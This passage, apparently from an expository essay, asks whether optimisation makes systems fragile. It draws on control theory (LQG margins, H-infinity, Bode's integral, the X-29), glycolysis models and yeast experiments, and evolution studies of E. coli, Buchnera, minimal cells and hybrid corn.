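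The regulator's guaranteed margins can also fail to protect it against delay. Raising q from 1 to 1,000 increases its phase margin from 62 to 87 degrees but cuts the delay it can tolerate from 0.27 to 0.045 seconds. This may be part of why Doyle (1996), in *Robust and optimal control*, calls the notion of guaranteed margins "a bit silly" and says the LQR guarantees had no practical value. *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026) takes a more favourable view. It compares such a regulator with another method for stopping an aircraft from rocking from side to side. Both have equally large margins at the tested settings, but the regulator's guarantee holds at every flight condition that a production design must cover. This could spare a designer from checking each one, provided that the likely errors are in gain and phase.

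The counterexample supports the weak claim, which concerns changes left out of the calculation. The LQG problem did not include actuator error, so a solution with almost no margin for it could still be optimal. But LQR left out the same error and kept a wide margin, so the omission alone doesn't show whether a design will be fragile. Neither does the optimal value of the objective function. Lehtomaki and colleagues mention a published LQG design whose behaviour over time looked quite reasonable, though its phase margin was less than 10 degrees. In 1978, Doyle advised testing the margins of each design separately.

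### Putting the model's error into the design

The first fix kept LQG but changed its assumptions. In *Robustness with observers*, Doyle and Stein (1979) gave a procedure, now called loop transfer recovery, that brings an LQG controller as close as the designer likes to the behaviour of the full-state regulator. When calculating the filter, the designer adds fictitious noise at the actuator and increases it step by step. Skogestad's enormous disturbance is the same adjustment.

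Lehtomaki and colleagues point out that this procedure works only for minimum-phase machines. Other machines can respond in the wrong direction at first, and a controller that reacts hard to that first movement makes things worse. The procedure recovers the margins at the actuator or the sensor, but not necessarily at both. Control theorists are still developing it. *An approach to the LQG/LTR design problem with specifications* (2025) is about using it to meet stated targets for performance and robustness.

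H-infinity control, which George Zames introduced in 1981, describes the model's error directly instead of representing it as fictitious noise. The designer states how large the error may be at each frequency, and the calculation treats it as an unknown block attached to the loop. If the error is a fraction δ of the nominal value, and the rest of the loop amplifies its effect by a factor of at most γ, the system is stable whenever γδ is less than 1. If γδ reaches 1, some error of the stated size will destabilise the system. In Doyle's example, γ is at least 17.9. To allow for any error of up to 20%, the designer must find a controller that keeps γ below 5.

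LQG and H-infinity control define optimal differently. LQG minimises the variance of the output under random noise, which depends on the response summed over all frequencies. H-infinity control minimises the largest amplification at any single frequency. In his 1996 history, Doyle admits that designing for noise that is always at the worst frequency would seem misguided, except that it lets engineers treat noise and model error in the same way. He writes, "We compromised on performance to get one norm that let us do everything."

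H-infinity design is robust optimisation in the sense used earlier, except that the controller must work for a set of possible machines rather than a list of environments. Doyle writes that by 1996 the distinction between optimal and robust control had effectively disappeared. The H-infinity guarantee likewise covers only the machines in the set, and every feedback design is subject to the limit known as Bode's integral.

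### Predictive and learned controllers

Most of the optimal controllers that concern Skogestad use model predictive control. At each step, the controller uses its model to calculate the best sequence of future inputs, applies the first one, takes a new measurement and repeats the calculation. He objects that most proofs of its stability assume perfect measurement of every state variable, as LQR does. Real plants need an estimator, and adding one can remove the stability margins, as a 1978 example showed.

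Recent work confirms that optimal controllers still depend on their models. *Model Predictive Control for output tracking with prescribed performance* (2026) describes the guarantees as precarious if the model deviates from the real system. *Discounted MPC and infinite-horizon optimal control under plant-model mismatch* (2026) proves that such controllers tolerate some model error, and that the bound on this error doesn't shrink as they plan farther ahead. But the tolerance may be small. *Certainty-equivalent adaptive MPC for uncertain nonlinear systems* (2026) has a similar theorem for a controller that updates its model as it runs, but it holds only if the uncertainty is "sufficiently small".

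The alternative is again to include the errors in the control problem. The controller in *Adaptive Output Feedback MPC with Guaranteed Stability and Robustness* (Dey and Bhasin, 2025) plans for a tube of possible paths instead of a single path, and widens the tube to cover errors in the estimated state. The paper proves that the controller remains stable despite unknown parameters, outside disturbances and incomplete measurements. Predictive control therefore inherits the weakness when its designer treats the estimate as exact, but a design that accounts for the errors can avoid it.

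Learning a controller from data instead of writing down a model does not avoid the problem. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2026) shows that the fragility returns as a need for data. The result covers any method that turns N recorded runs of a machine into a stabilising linear controller. If the machine has one unknown number and there are enough runs, the controller's average cost exceeds the optimum by at least H/(4·N·I), where H is how sharply the cost rises when that number is wrong and I is how much information each run gives about it.

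They apply this to a version of Doyle's machine that acts in discrete time steps, with the actuator's strength as the unknown. Let r be both the penalty on effort and the level of sensor noise. As r falls, the lowest possible cost settles at a constant, so the task looks no harder. But H grows in proportion to r^(−3/2), while the information from each run hardly changes. If r is a hundred times smaller, the learner therefore needs a thousand times as many runs to get equally close to the optimum. A better sensor makes learning harder here because it leads to a more aggressive optimal controller.

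Doyle had said that stable machines could also have vanishing margins, and Skogestad asked him for an example in a letter. Lee and colleagues give a related example, a machine that settles by itself but shows the same growth in H.

They also find that the regulator's guarantee fails in discrete time. Even with every state variable measured, their regulator becomes unstable if the gain rises by a fraction 2√r, which is 2% when r is 0.0001. This matters because all digital controllers work in discrete steps. In an email headed *Re: question about robustness of LQR controllers*, the control engineer Ian Postlethwaite (2000) explained that the margins of such designs approach the guaranteed ones as the sampling rate rises. Sampling fast enough restores most of the guarantee for a given machine, but no single rate is fast enough for every machine.

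More data solves the problem that Lee and colleagues pose, as long as the learner can represent the true machine. If the learner's model instead fixes one part of the actuator's effect at a value that is wrong by ε, the estimate of the other part still converges to the correct value, but the excess cost stays near ε² times H however many runs the learner collects. That cost grows without limit as r falls. With few runs, a fixed robust controller that ignores the data can do better than one fitted to them. Fictitious noise also helps here, though it sacrifices some performance once data are plentiful. These results don't cover adaptive controllers, which keep changing during use.

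Neural networks don't remove this weakness by themselves. *Generalizable Output Feedback Optimal Control via Transformers Without Explicit State Estimation* (2026) trains one network to imitate the optimal LQG controllers of many machines and compares its performance with the optimum for each machine. A network that perfectly imitated the controller in Doyle's example would have the same small stability margins, and this comparison would not measure them.

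Other researchers change the objective or restrict the choice of controllers. *Algorithmic Optimality Guarantees for Nonsmooth H∞ Output-Feedback Policy Search* (2026) studies how quickly standard search methods approach the best controller when they minimise the H-infinity measure. *React to Surprises* (2025) limits training to a family of neural controllers that all keep the loop stable over a wide range of conditions, so that stability doesn't depend on the reward or the training data. The family has to be broad enough to include controllers that perform well. Such designs may still contain a model. In *Parametrizations of All Stable Closed-loop Responses* (2024), the neural controller includes a copy of the machine's model, as Kalman's filter did, and the loop stays stable despite an error in the copy only if the trained part of the controller meets further conditions.

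## Why can feedback not protect against every disturbance?

A feedback controller cannot reduce every disturbance, even if its model of the machine is exactly right. In the 1940s, Hendrik Bode at Bell Labs showed that feedback which reduces disturbances at some frequencies must usually amplify them at others. Engineers later found that this limit explained a long argument about an experimental aircraft, and John Doyle and two colleagues applied it to how cells extract energy from sugar.

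### Bode's integral

In Black's amplifier, feedback divides the effect of a disturbance at the output by 1 + Aβ. Engineers write L for the amplification round any such loop and call S = 1/(1 + L) the sensitivity function. Both L and S vary with frequency. Feedback cuts disturbances to a tenth at frequencies where the size of S, written |S|, is 0.1, and doubles them where |S| is 2. It can amplify disturbances because every correction takes time, and a correction that arrives half a cycle late pushes in the same direction as the disturbance.

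The sensitivity function S also measures how close a system is to instability. The distance of the loop gain L from −1, the edge of instability, is 1/|S|. If |S| has a high peak, a small error in the model may destabilise the system.

Bode's integral, for a loop whose parts are all stable, is

∫ ln|S(ω)| dω = 0,

taken over all frequencies ω from zero to infinity. The logarithm is negative where feedback reduces disturbances and positive where it amplifies them, so the two areas must be equal. The result requires the loop's amplification to fall at least as fast as 1/ω² at high frequencies, which real loops do because motors and sensors respond slowly.

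Suppose a controller halves every disturbance up to 10 radians per second (about 1.6 cycles per second). The natural logarithm of a half is −0.69, so the area is −6.9. If the amplification is spread evenly between 10 and 20 radians per second, the controller doubles disturbances in that range, but if it is spread evenly between 10 and 40, they grow by only 26%.

In theory, Kalman's regulator does not amplify disturbances at any frequency. Its loop response stays at least a distance of 1 from −1, so |S| never exceeds 1. This is possible because its loop gain falls only as 1/ω at high frequencies, which assumes that the sensors and actuators respond instantly. Any real actuator adds lag, which makes the gain fall faster, and Bode's integral then applies.

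In *Respect the Unstable*, a 1989 lecture printed in 2003, the control engineer Gunter Stein suggested calling the conserved quantity "dirt" and compared a control designer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt but never get rid of it. Some theorists had replied that the dirt could be spread in a layer of any thinness over infinitely many high frequencies. Stein answered that this would require the loop to behave exactly as designed at all those frequencies, which no physical machine does. All the amplification has to fit below the highest frequency at which the hardware behaves predictably, which he called the available bandwidth.

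If a machine is unstable, so that a small deviation grows as e^(pt) when nobody corrects it, the integral equals πp instead of zero, and feedback must amplify disturbances more than it reduces them overall. Stein's example is balancing a stick on the hand, where p is the square root of gravity divided by the stick's length. He put a person's available bandwidth at 10 to 15 radians per second. At 12 radians per second, the lowest possible peak in |S| is about 2.3 for a one-metre stick, 4.5 for 30 centimetres and 13 for 10 centimetres, which is why nobody can balance a pencil for long.

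Bode's integral applies to careless designs as well as optimised ones, so it doesn't show that optimisation makes systems brittle. But optimising a controller moves the amplification to frequencies where the designer expects few disturbances. If disturbances later arrive at those frequencies, the controller makes them worse. The forest with few firebreaks where sparks were rare is vulnerable in the same way, except that feedback must always amplify disturbances at some frequencies.

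### The X-29

The designers of the X-29, an American research aircraft with forward-swept wings, deliberately made it unstable. A stable aeroplane needs a tail that pushes down to balance it, which works against the wings and adds weight. Without that tail the X-29 was more efficient, but in some conditions its instability grew at a rate p of 6 radians per second, so a small change in pitch would double in about 0.12 seconds. Stein compared flying it by hand to balancing a one-foot stick.

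Several teams tried to design a controller that met the military's usual requirements, and none succeeded. Stein, whose employer Honeywell supplied the control system, later showed why with a short calculation. He assumed that |S| rises steadily from zero to a peak M at a frequency Ω₁, stays there up to the available bandwidth Ωₐ, and equals 1 beyond it. Putting this shape into the integral gives

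Ωₐ ln M − Ω₁ = πp, so M = e^((πp + Ω₁)/Ωₐ).

Stein took 3 radians per second for Ω₁, the range over which the pilot needs good control, and 40 for Ωₐ, the available bandwidth. The formula gives a peak M of about 1.73, which Stein rounded to 1.75. A stable aircraft with the same hardware would need a peak of only 1.08. The military wanted a phase margin of 45 degrees, which the peak alone guarantees only if M is no more than 1.31. To bring M that low, the X-29 would have needed an available bandwidth of about 82 radians per second. Stein's best realistic version had a phase margin of 35 degrees, and the aircraft flew only because the authorities relaxed the requirement. His rule of thumb was that available bandwidth should be at least ten times p, but the X-29's was less than seven times p.

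In *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, Grauer checked this analysis at NASA using six detailed models of the X-29. Bode's integral held to every decimal place he reported. For one model with p = 3.0517, three versions of the control loop had different peaks, but the integral was 9.5872, or 3.0517π, for each.

Stein's simplified formula was less accurate. In the two most unstable models, p was about 5.1 and the peaks were 2.7 and 2.0, but the formula gives about 1.6 with Stein's other numbers. The phase margins were still about 35 degrees, as Stein had calculated. Grauer also found that 40 radians per second was a reasonable bandwidth, but for a different reason. Stein had attributed the limit to the bending of the airframe and the speed of the computers. According to NASA's documents, the first bending began at about 70 radians per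 second and the computers were fast enough. The main limit was the actuators, which slowed down at about 20 radians per second, and part of the control law compensated for this. In one model, this compensation raised the effective bandwidth from 16 to 40 radians per second. The available bandwidth therefore depends partly on the controller, although Stein had treated it as a fixed property of the hardware.

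This matters for anyone who wants to use the formula before building an aircraft. Grauer tried it on the X-59, a supersonic aircraft designed to make a quieter boom. In its most unstable condition, the X-59 is about half as unstable as the X-29, but its structure begins to bend at about half the frequency. For that condition, reasonable guesses from the hardware give a peak between 1.5 and 2.2, whereas the average curve Grauer fitted to 203 detailed models gives about 2.7. He concludes that Stein's method gives useful insight but is too imprecise to replace detailed analysis. The X-59's margins were adequate when he measured them directly, though engineers had already set lower requirements to suit its mission.

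Feedback can also fail when a disturbance is too large. The integral assumes that the controller can always push twice as hard against a disturbance twice as large, but a control surface can move only so far and so fast. An unstable machine that strays too far therefore cannot recover, whatever the controller does. Stein reports that these limits contributed to two crashes of the Swedish Gripen fighter, in 1989 and 1993. He gives a similar account of the Chernobyl reactor, which was unstable at low power. Even moving at full speed, its control rods could not stop the reaction from rising.

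### Spending ATP to make ATP

Cells face a version of the X-29's problem in glycolysis, the series of reactions that breaks down glucose to make ATP, the molecule that carries energy round the cell. The early reactions use up two molecules of ATP, and the later ones produce four. A process like this, which needs its own product to run, is autocatalytic. Chandra, Buzi and Doyle (2011), in *Glycolytic Oscillations and Limits on Robust Efficiency*, reduced it to two variables, the amount of ATP, y, and the amount of partly processed sugar, x:

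rate of change of x = v₁ − v₂

rate of change of y = −q·v₁ + (q + 1)·v₂ − (1 + d)

Here v₁ is the speed of the early reactions, which the enzyme PFK controls, and v₂ is the speed of the later ones, which the enzyme PK controls. The pathway spends q molecules of ATP for each one it gains, so q is 1 in real glycolysis. The cell normally uses 1 unit of ATP per unit of time, and d is any extra demand. The speeds are

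v₁ = 2y^a/(1 + y^(2h)) and v₂ = 2kx/(1 + y^(2g)).

ATP is an ingredient in the first reaction and speeds it up with strength a, which is also 1. It inhibits PFK with strength h and PK with strength g. The constant k is the rate of the later reactions, and it rises if the cell has more or better enzyme. Chandra and colleagues chose the units so that y is 1 when demand is normal.

Now suppose demand rises slightly and stays there. Once the cell has settled, x is constant, so v₁ equals v₂. Each round of the pathway then gains one ATP, so v₁ must equal 1 + d. Near the normal level, a change of Δy in ATP changes v₁ by (a − h)Δy. Setting this equal to d gives

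|Δy/d| = 1/(h − a).

When h, the strength of PFK inhibition, is 3, a 10% rise in demand lowers ATP by 5%. This drop is the steady-state error. A larger h reduces the error, but that does not necessarily mean a cell should make h as large as possible.

However, PFK spends ATP before the later reactions repay it. When ATP falls, PFK speeds up and at first makes the shortage worse. In the equations for small deviations, this enlarges a shortage at a rate of q(h − a). Two effects work against it. The later reactions clear the partly processed sugar at a rate of k, and the inhibition of PK damps changes in ATP at a rate of g(1 + q). The cell is stable only if the damping is stronger:

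q(h − a) < k + g(1 + q).

It must also have h greater than a, or ATP would run away from its normal level. Combining the stability condition with the formula for the error gives

steady-state error > q/(k + g(1 + q)).

With q = 1 and k = 1, the bound is 1 if ATP does not inhibit PK (g = 0) and 1/3 if ATP inhibits PK with g = 1. At the bound, the cell's ATP level begins to oscillate indefinitely.

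| Rate of later reactions, k | Inhibition of PK, g | Limit on h | Limit on steady-state error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 1/5 |

A cell can steady its ATP supply by making three times as much of the later enzymes in glycolysis, or by making a more complex pyruvate kinase that responds to ATP. Both use resources. A cell that does neither must accept a larger error in its ATP supply or risk oscillations.

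Chandra and colleagues simulated the full equations after a sudden change in demand. With q = 1 and no inhibition of PK, h = 2 left a large steady error. Raising h to 3 reduced the error but made ATP fluctuate more before settling, and at h = 4 ATP kept oscillating. (These results imply that k was above 2 and at most 3, since with k = 1 the cell would already oscillate at h = 3.) Adding inhibition of PK with g = 1 made the cell stable at h = 4. With q = 0, the pathway no longer spent ATP, and the cell was stable at every positive h.

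Inhibiting PK also protects the cell against variation in its own enzymes. With g = 1, the system is stable for any h between 1 and 3, whatever the value of k. Chandra and colleagues say that most estimates for real cells fall within the corresponding range. If evolution did optimise glycolysis, this is evidence against the strong claim, because the design appears to use resources for robustness.

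### How general is the limit?

The bound on steady-state error assumes that ATP inhibits PFK with a constant strength. A more elaborate controller, such as one that responds to accumulated error, could achieve a smaller steady-state error. Chandra and colleagues therefore also derived limits for any linear controller that measures ATP, acts on PFK and does not change over time. With any such controller, the ratio of the change in ATP to the change in demand must be at least q/(k + qg) at some frequency of demand. When q and k are both 1, this minimum is 1 without inhibition of PK (g = 0) and 1/2 with g = 1.

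They also proved a stricter version of Bode's integral for this system. It gives little weight to frequencies above k/q, so the cell has to fit nearly all its amplification below that frequency, much as the X-29 has to fit its own within its available bandwidth. A cell has a narrower range of frequencies to use if its later reactions are slow or if it consumes more ATP for the same net yield.

The nonlinearity of real cells may not matter much. In *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Autocatalytic Pathways*, Siami, Motee and colleagues (2017) kept the nonlinear equations and allowed any stabilising control of PFK that responds to the state of the pathway. They found the same limit, q/(k + qg), on how well the cell can suppress disturbances, and that better performance requires greater tradeoffs in pathways with more intermediate steps.

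A cell can get round these limits if it doesn't meet their assumptions. Chandra (2013) shows in *Limits and Tradeoffs in the Control of Autocatalytic Systems* that the condition for stability is less strict if the partly processed sugar also inhibits PFK, though this requires a more complex enzyme. Preparing for a disturbance before it arrives can also help, because Bode's result applies to controllers that react to what has already happened. Chandra and colleagues suggest that daily body clocks and senses such as sight help organisms avoid the worst effects of Bode's limit.

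### Do real cells behave this way?

The theory implies that cells with low k are the most likely to oscillate. To test this, Chandra and colleagues grew yeast on ethanol, which reduced the average level of two of the later enzymes by about 17% and 29%. They then switched the cells abruptly to glucose and blocked respiration with cyanide. Some cells fluctuated before settling down, including about 30% of those they had starved first, but none kept oscillating. The period of the fluctuations was close to the 36 seconds that others had found in dense suspensions of yeast. Cells grown on glucose did not fluctuate.

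This agrees with the theory, but it is a weak test because growing yeast on ethanol changes much more than k. Older experiments with yeast extracts offer some further support. Researchers pumped extract and glucose through a tank and saw oscillations only at intermediate flow rates, a pattern Chandra reproduced with the model at k = 0.2. *Reconstruction of a Self-sustaining System of Oscillating Glycolytic Reactions in Artificial Microreactors* also reports that the starting concentrations of enzymes and substrates determine whether an extract oscillates.

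Later experiments have weakened a 2011 argument by Chandra and colleagues, who took the absence of sustained oscillations in isolated cells as a sign that intact cells are robust. Chandra's thesis describes a 2012 study in which Gustavsson and colleagues held single yeast cells in place with light and saw about 40% of them keep oscillating. Dodd and Kralj found sustained oscillations in single cells without using cyanide (*Live Cell Imaging Reveals pH Oscillations in Saccharomyces cerevisiae During Metabolic Transitions*, 2017). After the yeast had spent three hours in a closed tube, up to 91% of the cells oscillated when they received glucose.

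These findings don't contradict the bound, which allows a cell to oscillate if its enzyme levels put it on the unstable side of the line. In Dodd and Kralj's experiments, growing conditions had been getting worse for the cells that oscillated, while fast-growing cells did not oscillate, which fits the idea that enzyme levels matter. But cells from the same batch oscillated under a gel and not in a drop of liquid, and the two-variable model contains nothing to explain the difference. Dodd and Kralj also produced metabolic oscillations by switching the acidity of the cells' surroundings every 20 seconds, but the model doesn't include acidity either.

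Chandra and colleagues interpret oscillation as a side effect of keeping ATP steady with few enzymes, with no purpose of its own. Dodd and Kralj found that cells that oscillated longer took longer to bud (correlation 0.61). This could mean that oscillation hinders growth, or that cells in poor condition both oscillate and grow slowly. Dodd and Kralj suggest a third possibility, that oscillations slow glycolysis and so protect a cell from damage while it restarts.

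Others also think the oscillations are useful. *Modelling chronotaxicity of cellular energy metabolism* cites evidence that they help keep ATP high relative to its spent form, ADP. The review *The return of metabolism* reports that glycolysis also oscillates in heart cells and in the pancreatic cells that release insulin. *Thermodynamic optimality of glycolytic oscillations* (2021) places the normal working condition of its model just inside the boundary of the oscillating region, and connects this with the loss of regular insulin pulses when glucose is high.

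The two views are compatible, because evolution could have found a use for an oscillation that arose as a side effect. Chandra and colleagues propose mutating the enzymes, which would test the bound more directly than changing the yeast's food. If they are right, yeast whose PK responds less to ATP should start oscillating at higher levels of the later enzymes than ordinary yeast does. To find out whether the oscillation is useful, researchers would also have to stop it without changing the cell's average ATP supply and see whether the cell did worse.

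## What happens to organisms that live for long in one environment?

Organisms that live for thousands of generations in one environment usually get better at living there and often get worse at living elsewhere. The improvement may cause the losses, and such a trade-off would be good evidence that optimisation reduces robustness. But an ability can also decay because nothing in the environment requires it. A long experiment with bacteria suggests that decay matters more than trade-offs, at least for the range of foods the bacteria can use.

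### Twelve populations of E. coli

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started 12 populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from one ancestral strain. *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories in the long-term evolution* (Lenski, Wiser and colleagues, 2015) describes the routine. Every day a researcher moves 0.1 ml of each culture into 9.9 ml of fresh liquid at 37 °C, which contains a little glucose as food. The bacteria multiply a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 doublings, or generations, before the glucose runs out and growth stops. Every 500 generations the researchers freeze a sample. Frozen bacteria revive when thawed, so later generations can compete against their ancestors. According to *The stagnation paradox* (2021), the populations had reached 73,500 generations when the pandemic interrupted the experiment.

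To measure fitness, the researchers put two strains in the same flask and divide one growth rate by the other. The curve that best fits the average fitness after t generations, relative to the ancestor, is

fitness = (1 + 0.00515t)^0.095.

This gives a fitness of 1.26 after 2,000 generations, 1.55 after 20,000 and 1.72 after 60,000. Lenski and Travisano (1994), in *Dynamics of adaptation and diversification*, had found that fitness barely changed between generations 5,000 and 10,000, which suggested a ceiling. A rival curve with a ceiling of 1.70 predicts an improvement of only 1.3% between generations 40,000 and 60,000. Lenski and colleagues measured 5.1%, and all nine populations they tested had improved.

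The bacteria had not reached a limit even after 60,000 generations. This is consistent with Kitano's reply that trade-offs appear only in sufficiently optimised systems. Fitness in this experiment means only success in competition. When the evolved populations grow alone, they produce fewer cells than the ancestor.

### Two ways to lose an ability

Cooper (2000), in *Consequences of Ecological Specialization in Long-Term Evolving Populations of Escherichia coli*, asked whether adapting to one environment necessarily causes losses in others. In a study published the same year, he and Lenski gave bacteria from the first 20,000 generations of these populations 95 different carbon sources and used a commercial test to measure how strongly they respired on each. Many of the populations had lost the same abilities, and most of the losses came early, when fitness on glucose was rising fastest. Cooper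 (2014), in *The Origins of Specialization*, later reassessed their answer.

Two mechanisms could explain such losses. In a true trade-off, which biologists call antagonistic pleiotropy, a mutation that helps in the current environment does harm in another. In mutation accumulation, a mutation damages a gene that the organism isn't using. The mutation neither helps nor harms the organism in its current environment, so selection doesn't remove it, and it may spread through the population by chance.

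The second mechanism, the accumulation of harmless mutations, should be slow. If each of N cells acquires harmless mutations at a rate of u per generation, the population gains Nu of them each generation. Each has a 1/N chance of spreading to every cell, so on average u mutations per generation do so, whatever the size of the population. The ancestor's mutation rate was about 0.001 per genome per generation, which gives about 20 such mutations in 20,000 generations, scattered over the whole genome. That is too few to explain why so many populations lost the same abilities, and Cooper and Lenski concluded that trade-offs were responsible.

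In a second test, they compared populations that had become "mutators", with a defect in DNA repair that raises the mutation rate about a hundredfold, with the other populations. If accumulation caused the losses, the mutators should have lost many more abilities. They had lost somewhat more, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Measuring growth instead of respiration

Leiby and Marx repeated the respiration test in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution* (2014) and found it misleading. The evolved bacteria respired less than their ancestor even on glucose, the food on which their fitness had risen so much. In 156 of 702 combinations of strain and food, the bacteria respired but did not grow.

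They therefore measured growth rates directly, in well-shaken cultures with one food each. The earlier study had found widespread losses on most of these foods, so the choice of foods made a finding of specialisation more likely. The table shows the number of combinations of strain and food in which the evolved bacteria grew faster or slower than the ancestor. The second and third rows come from the paper, and the other two were calculated by subtracting from its totals.

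| Generations and type of strain | Faster than the ancestor | Slower than the ancestor |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000, normal mutation rate | 118 | 58 |
| 20,000, mutators | 47 | 41 |
| 50,000, normal mutation rate | 80 | 52 |
| 50,000, mutators | 39 | 115 |

After 20,000 generations on glucose, the bacteria's growth on other foods had improved more often than it had worsened. By 50,000 generations losses outnumbered gains overall, but only because of the mutators, which are strains with unusually high mutation rates. Five of the seven mutators grew more slowly, or not at all, on nearly every food except those they had probably met during the experiment.

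Cooling the cultures gave further evidence of decay. Random changes to a protein tend to make it less stable, and a slightly unstable protein may still work at a lower temperature. At 30 °C instead of 37 °C, the mutators grew again in 35 of the 61 cases where they had completely lost the ability. The other strains recovered in only 6 of 23 such cases.

Some true trade-offs remain. Every population lost the ability to use the sugar ribose early on, and Cooper reports that by 20,000 generations all of them grew less well above 40 °C and below 20 °C. These temperature results fit the view that optimisation reduces robustness much better than the food results do. Leiby and Marx also acknowledge that populations may have acquired different helpful mutations, each with its own side effects, so trade-offs need not produce the same losses in every population. Researchers would have to test the mutations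 one at a time to settle the matter.

Bacteria may have become better at using foods they were never given partly because some of those foods were in the flasks anyway. The bacteria excrete acetate while they eat glucose, then spend most of the day with no glucose left, and acetate was the food on which they improved most consistently. Some mutations also seem to help growth in general. *Experimental evolution of the grain of metabolic specialization in yeast* gives the rule that similar tasks are less likely to interfere with each other, which suggests that the ability to use foods processed much like glucose should have declined least. Leiby and Marx tested this with a model of 2,382 chemical reactions in *E. coli* and found no such relationship.

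Organisms may specialise faster in a varied environment than in a constant one. Leiby and Marx contrast their results with experiments in which bacteria had several foods at once, or surroundings that varied from place to place. Those lineages specialised within tens or hundreds of generations, and trade-offs appeared to be the main cause. In such conditions, selection can favour different abilities in different lineages. In the constant environment of Lenski's flasks, the bacteria became much fitter on glucose for 20,000 generations without a general loss of fitness on other foods. This is strong evidence against the claim that optimisation always reduces robustness.

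The mutators show that organisms in a stable environment can lose an ability even when losing it brings no benefit. If a trade-off causes the loss, preserving the ability means accepting lower performance in the usual environment. But if decay causes it, occasional periods in which the organism needs the ability might be enough to preserve it.

### A bacterium that lives inside aphids

*Buchnera* is a bacterium that has lived inside the cells of aphids for more than 100 million years. Aphids feed on plant sap, which lacks some of the amino acids they need, and *Buchnera* makes these for them. Aphid mothers pass the bacterium to their offspring. Its chromosome is about 11% the size of *E. coli*'s, according to *Repeated horizontal acquisition of lagriamide-producing symbionts in Lagriinae beetles* (2024).

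The last common ancestor of living *Buchnera* strains had 616 protein-coding genes. *Genome sequence of the English grain aphid, Sitobion avenae and its endosymbiont* cites a comparison of 39 strains that had between 354 and 587 genes each, with only 257 present in all of them. *Comparative genomics of the primary endosymbiont Buchnera aphidicola in aphid hosts* (2024) compared 72 genomes and found 256 shared genes.

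Two things make these losses likely. The host supplies many substances, so the bacterium no longer needs the genes for making them. *Sequence Conservation and Functional Constraint on Intergenic Spacers in Reduced Genomes* describes a strain that can no longer make ornithine, a precursor of the amino acid arginine, possibly because its host drinks sap rich in arginine. The bacteria also live in small, isolated populations, where slightly harmful mutations can spread by chance. As a rule of thumb, selection can't reliably remove a mutation that reduces fitness by less than about 1/N, where N is the population size. In Lenski's flasks N never fell below about five million, so selection could remove all but the mildest harmful mutations. *Buchnera* doesn't acquire genes from other bacteria, so a strain that loses a gene has no obvious way to get it back.

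*Buchnera* also provides an unusually clear example of a true trade-off. *Aphid Thermal Tolerance Is Governed by a Point Mutation in Bacterial Symbionts* (Dunbar, Wilson and colleagues, 2007) reports a mutation that deletes one letter of DNA next to a gene for a heat-shock protein, which helps other proteins survive high temperatures. The mutation almost stops the gene from responding to heat. It had taken over twice in laboratory aphids that the researchers kept cool.

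Dunbar and colleagues compared aphids whose *Buchnera* differed only in this deletion. They exposed two-day-old aphids to 35 °C for four hours, about what an aphid might experience after falling from a leaf onto hot ground. Aphids with the mutant *Buchnera* then had few or no offspring, and when they reached adulthood they contained less than 0.1% of the usual number of *Buchnera*. The other aphids kept about 30% and could still reproduce. But at a constant 15 °C or 20 °C, aphids with the mutant *Buchnera* produced young at a higher rate. The benefit was small enough that an earlier, smaller experiment did not detect it at 20 °C.

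Here the same mutation causes both the gain and the loss. It also occurs in wild aphids. Dunbar and colleagues found it in 13% of their field samples. It appeared in samples from Wisconsin and New York but not in those from Arizona or Utah, as we would expect if heat selects against it.

### A cell with almost half its genes removed

Some bacteria inside other sap-sucking insects have genomes of little more than 100,000 DNA letters, according to *Convergent extreme reductive evolution in ancient planthopper symbioses* (2026). They can survive with so few because their hosts carry out many of the functions they need to live. The smallest genome anyone has designed for a bacterium living on its own, in a rich broth, has 531,000 letters.

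Researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute made that genome by removing 428 genes from a synthetic version of *Mycoplasma mycoides*, a bacterium that infects animals. They first disrupted genes to find out which ones the cell needed. *Trimming the genomic fat* explains that the first design did not produce a living cell. Some genes were "quasi-essential", so a cell could survive without them but grew badly. In other cases, the cell could lose either of two genes but not both, because each could make up for the loss of the other. *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell* adds that 149 of the genes the researchers kept had no known specific function when they published the working design.

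The minimal cell took about 180 minutes to divide, compared with about 60 for the cell it came from. It was therefore simpler but not better optimised, even in the broth its makers had designed it for. Many of the genes they removed had been useful under nominal conditions.

In *Evolution of a minimal cell*, Moger-Reischer, Glass and colleagues (2023) studied how a cell with a minimal genome evolved by natural selection. The cell had 493 genes, including a few that researchers had restored to make it easier to handle, while the original cell had 901. Removing the genes had cut its fitness by 53%. The researchers grew four populations of each kind for 300 days, or about 2,000 generations, moving 1% of each culture to fresh broth every day. By the end, the minimal cells were 99.8% as fit as the original cell had been before the experiment. The original cells had also improved during that time,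 so the minimal cells were still less fit than they were.

Moger-Reischer and colleagues conclude from this impressive recovery that cells are robust to streamlining over time. However, they measured fitness only in the broth in which the cells had evolved, so the experiment doesn't test whether the minimal cell could cope with a different food or temperature.

According to *Adaptive laboratory evolution of a genome-reduced Escherichia coli*, most *E. coli* strains with artificially reduced genomes grow normally in rich broth, but often grow more slowly than normal in a minimal medium, where a cell must make most of its own components. A researcher who tested them only in broth would wrongly conclude that the missing genes had done nothing.

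### One cytoplasm in most of the corn

People can create a similar weakness much faster than evolution does. *Southern Corn Leaf Blight* (Bruns, 2017) estimates that a fungus destroyed about 15% of the American corn crop in 1970, at a cost of US$1 billion. Almost all of that year's crop shared one feature that made it susceptible.

American farmers grew hybrid corn, which seed companies produce by crossing two inbred lines. To get only hybrid seed, a company must stop the seed-bearing plants from pollinating themselves. Workers used to do this by pulling off the tassels, the male flowers, by hand. Breeders then found a line that made no working pollen. The trait came from the cytoplasm, the part of the cell outside the nucleus, which a plant inherits from its mother. This "Texas" cytoplasm made hybrid seed cheaper, and breeders could put it into many varieties without changing the genes in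 the nucleus. By 1970 an estimated 85% to 90% of the corn grown in the United States contained it.

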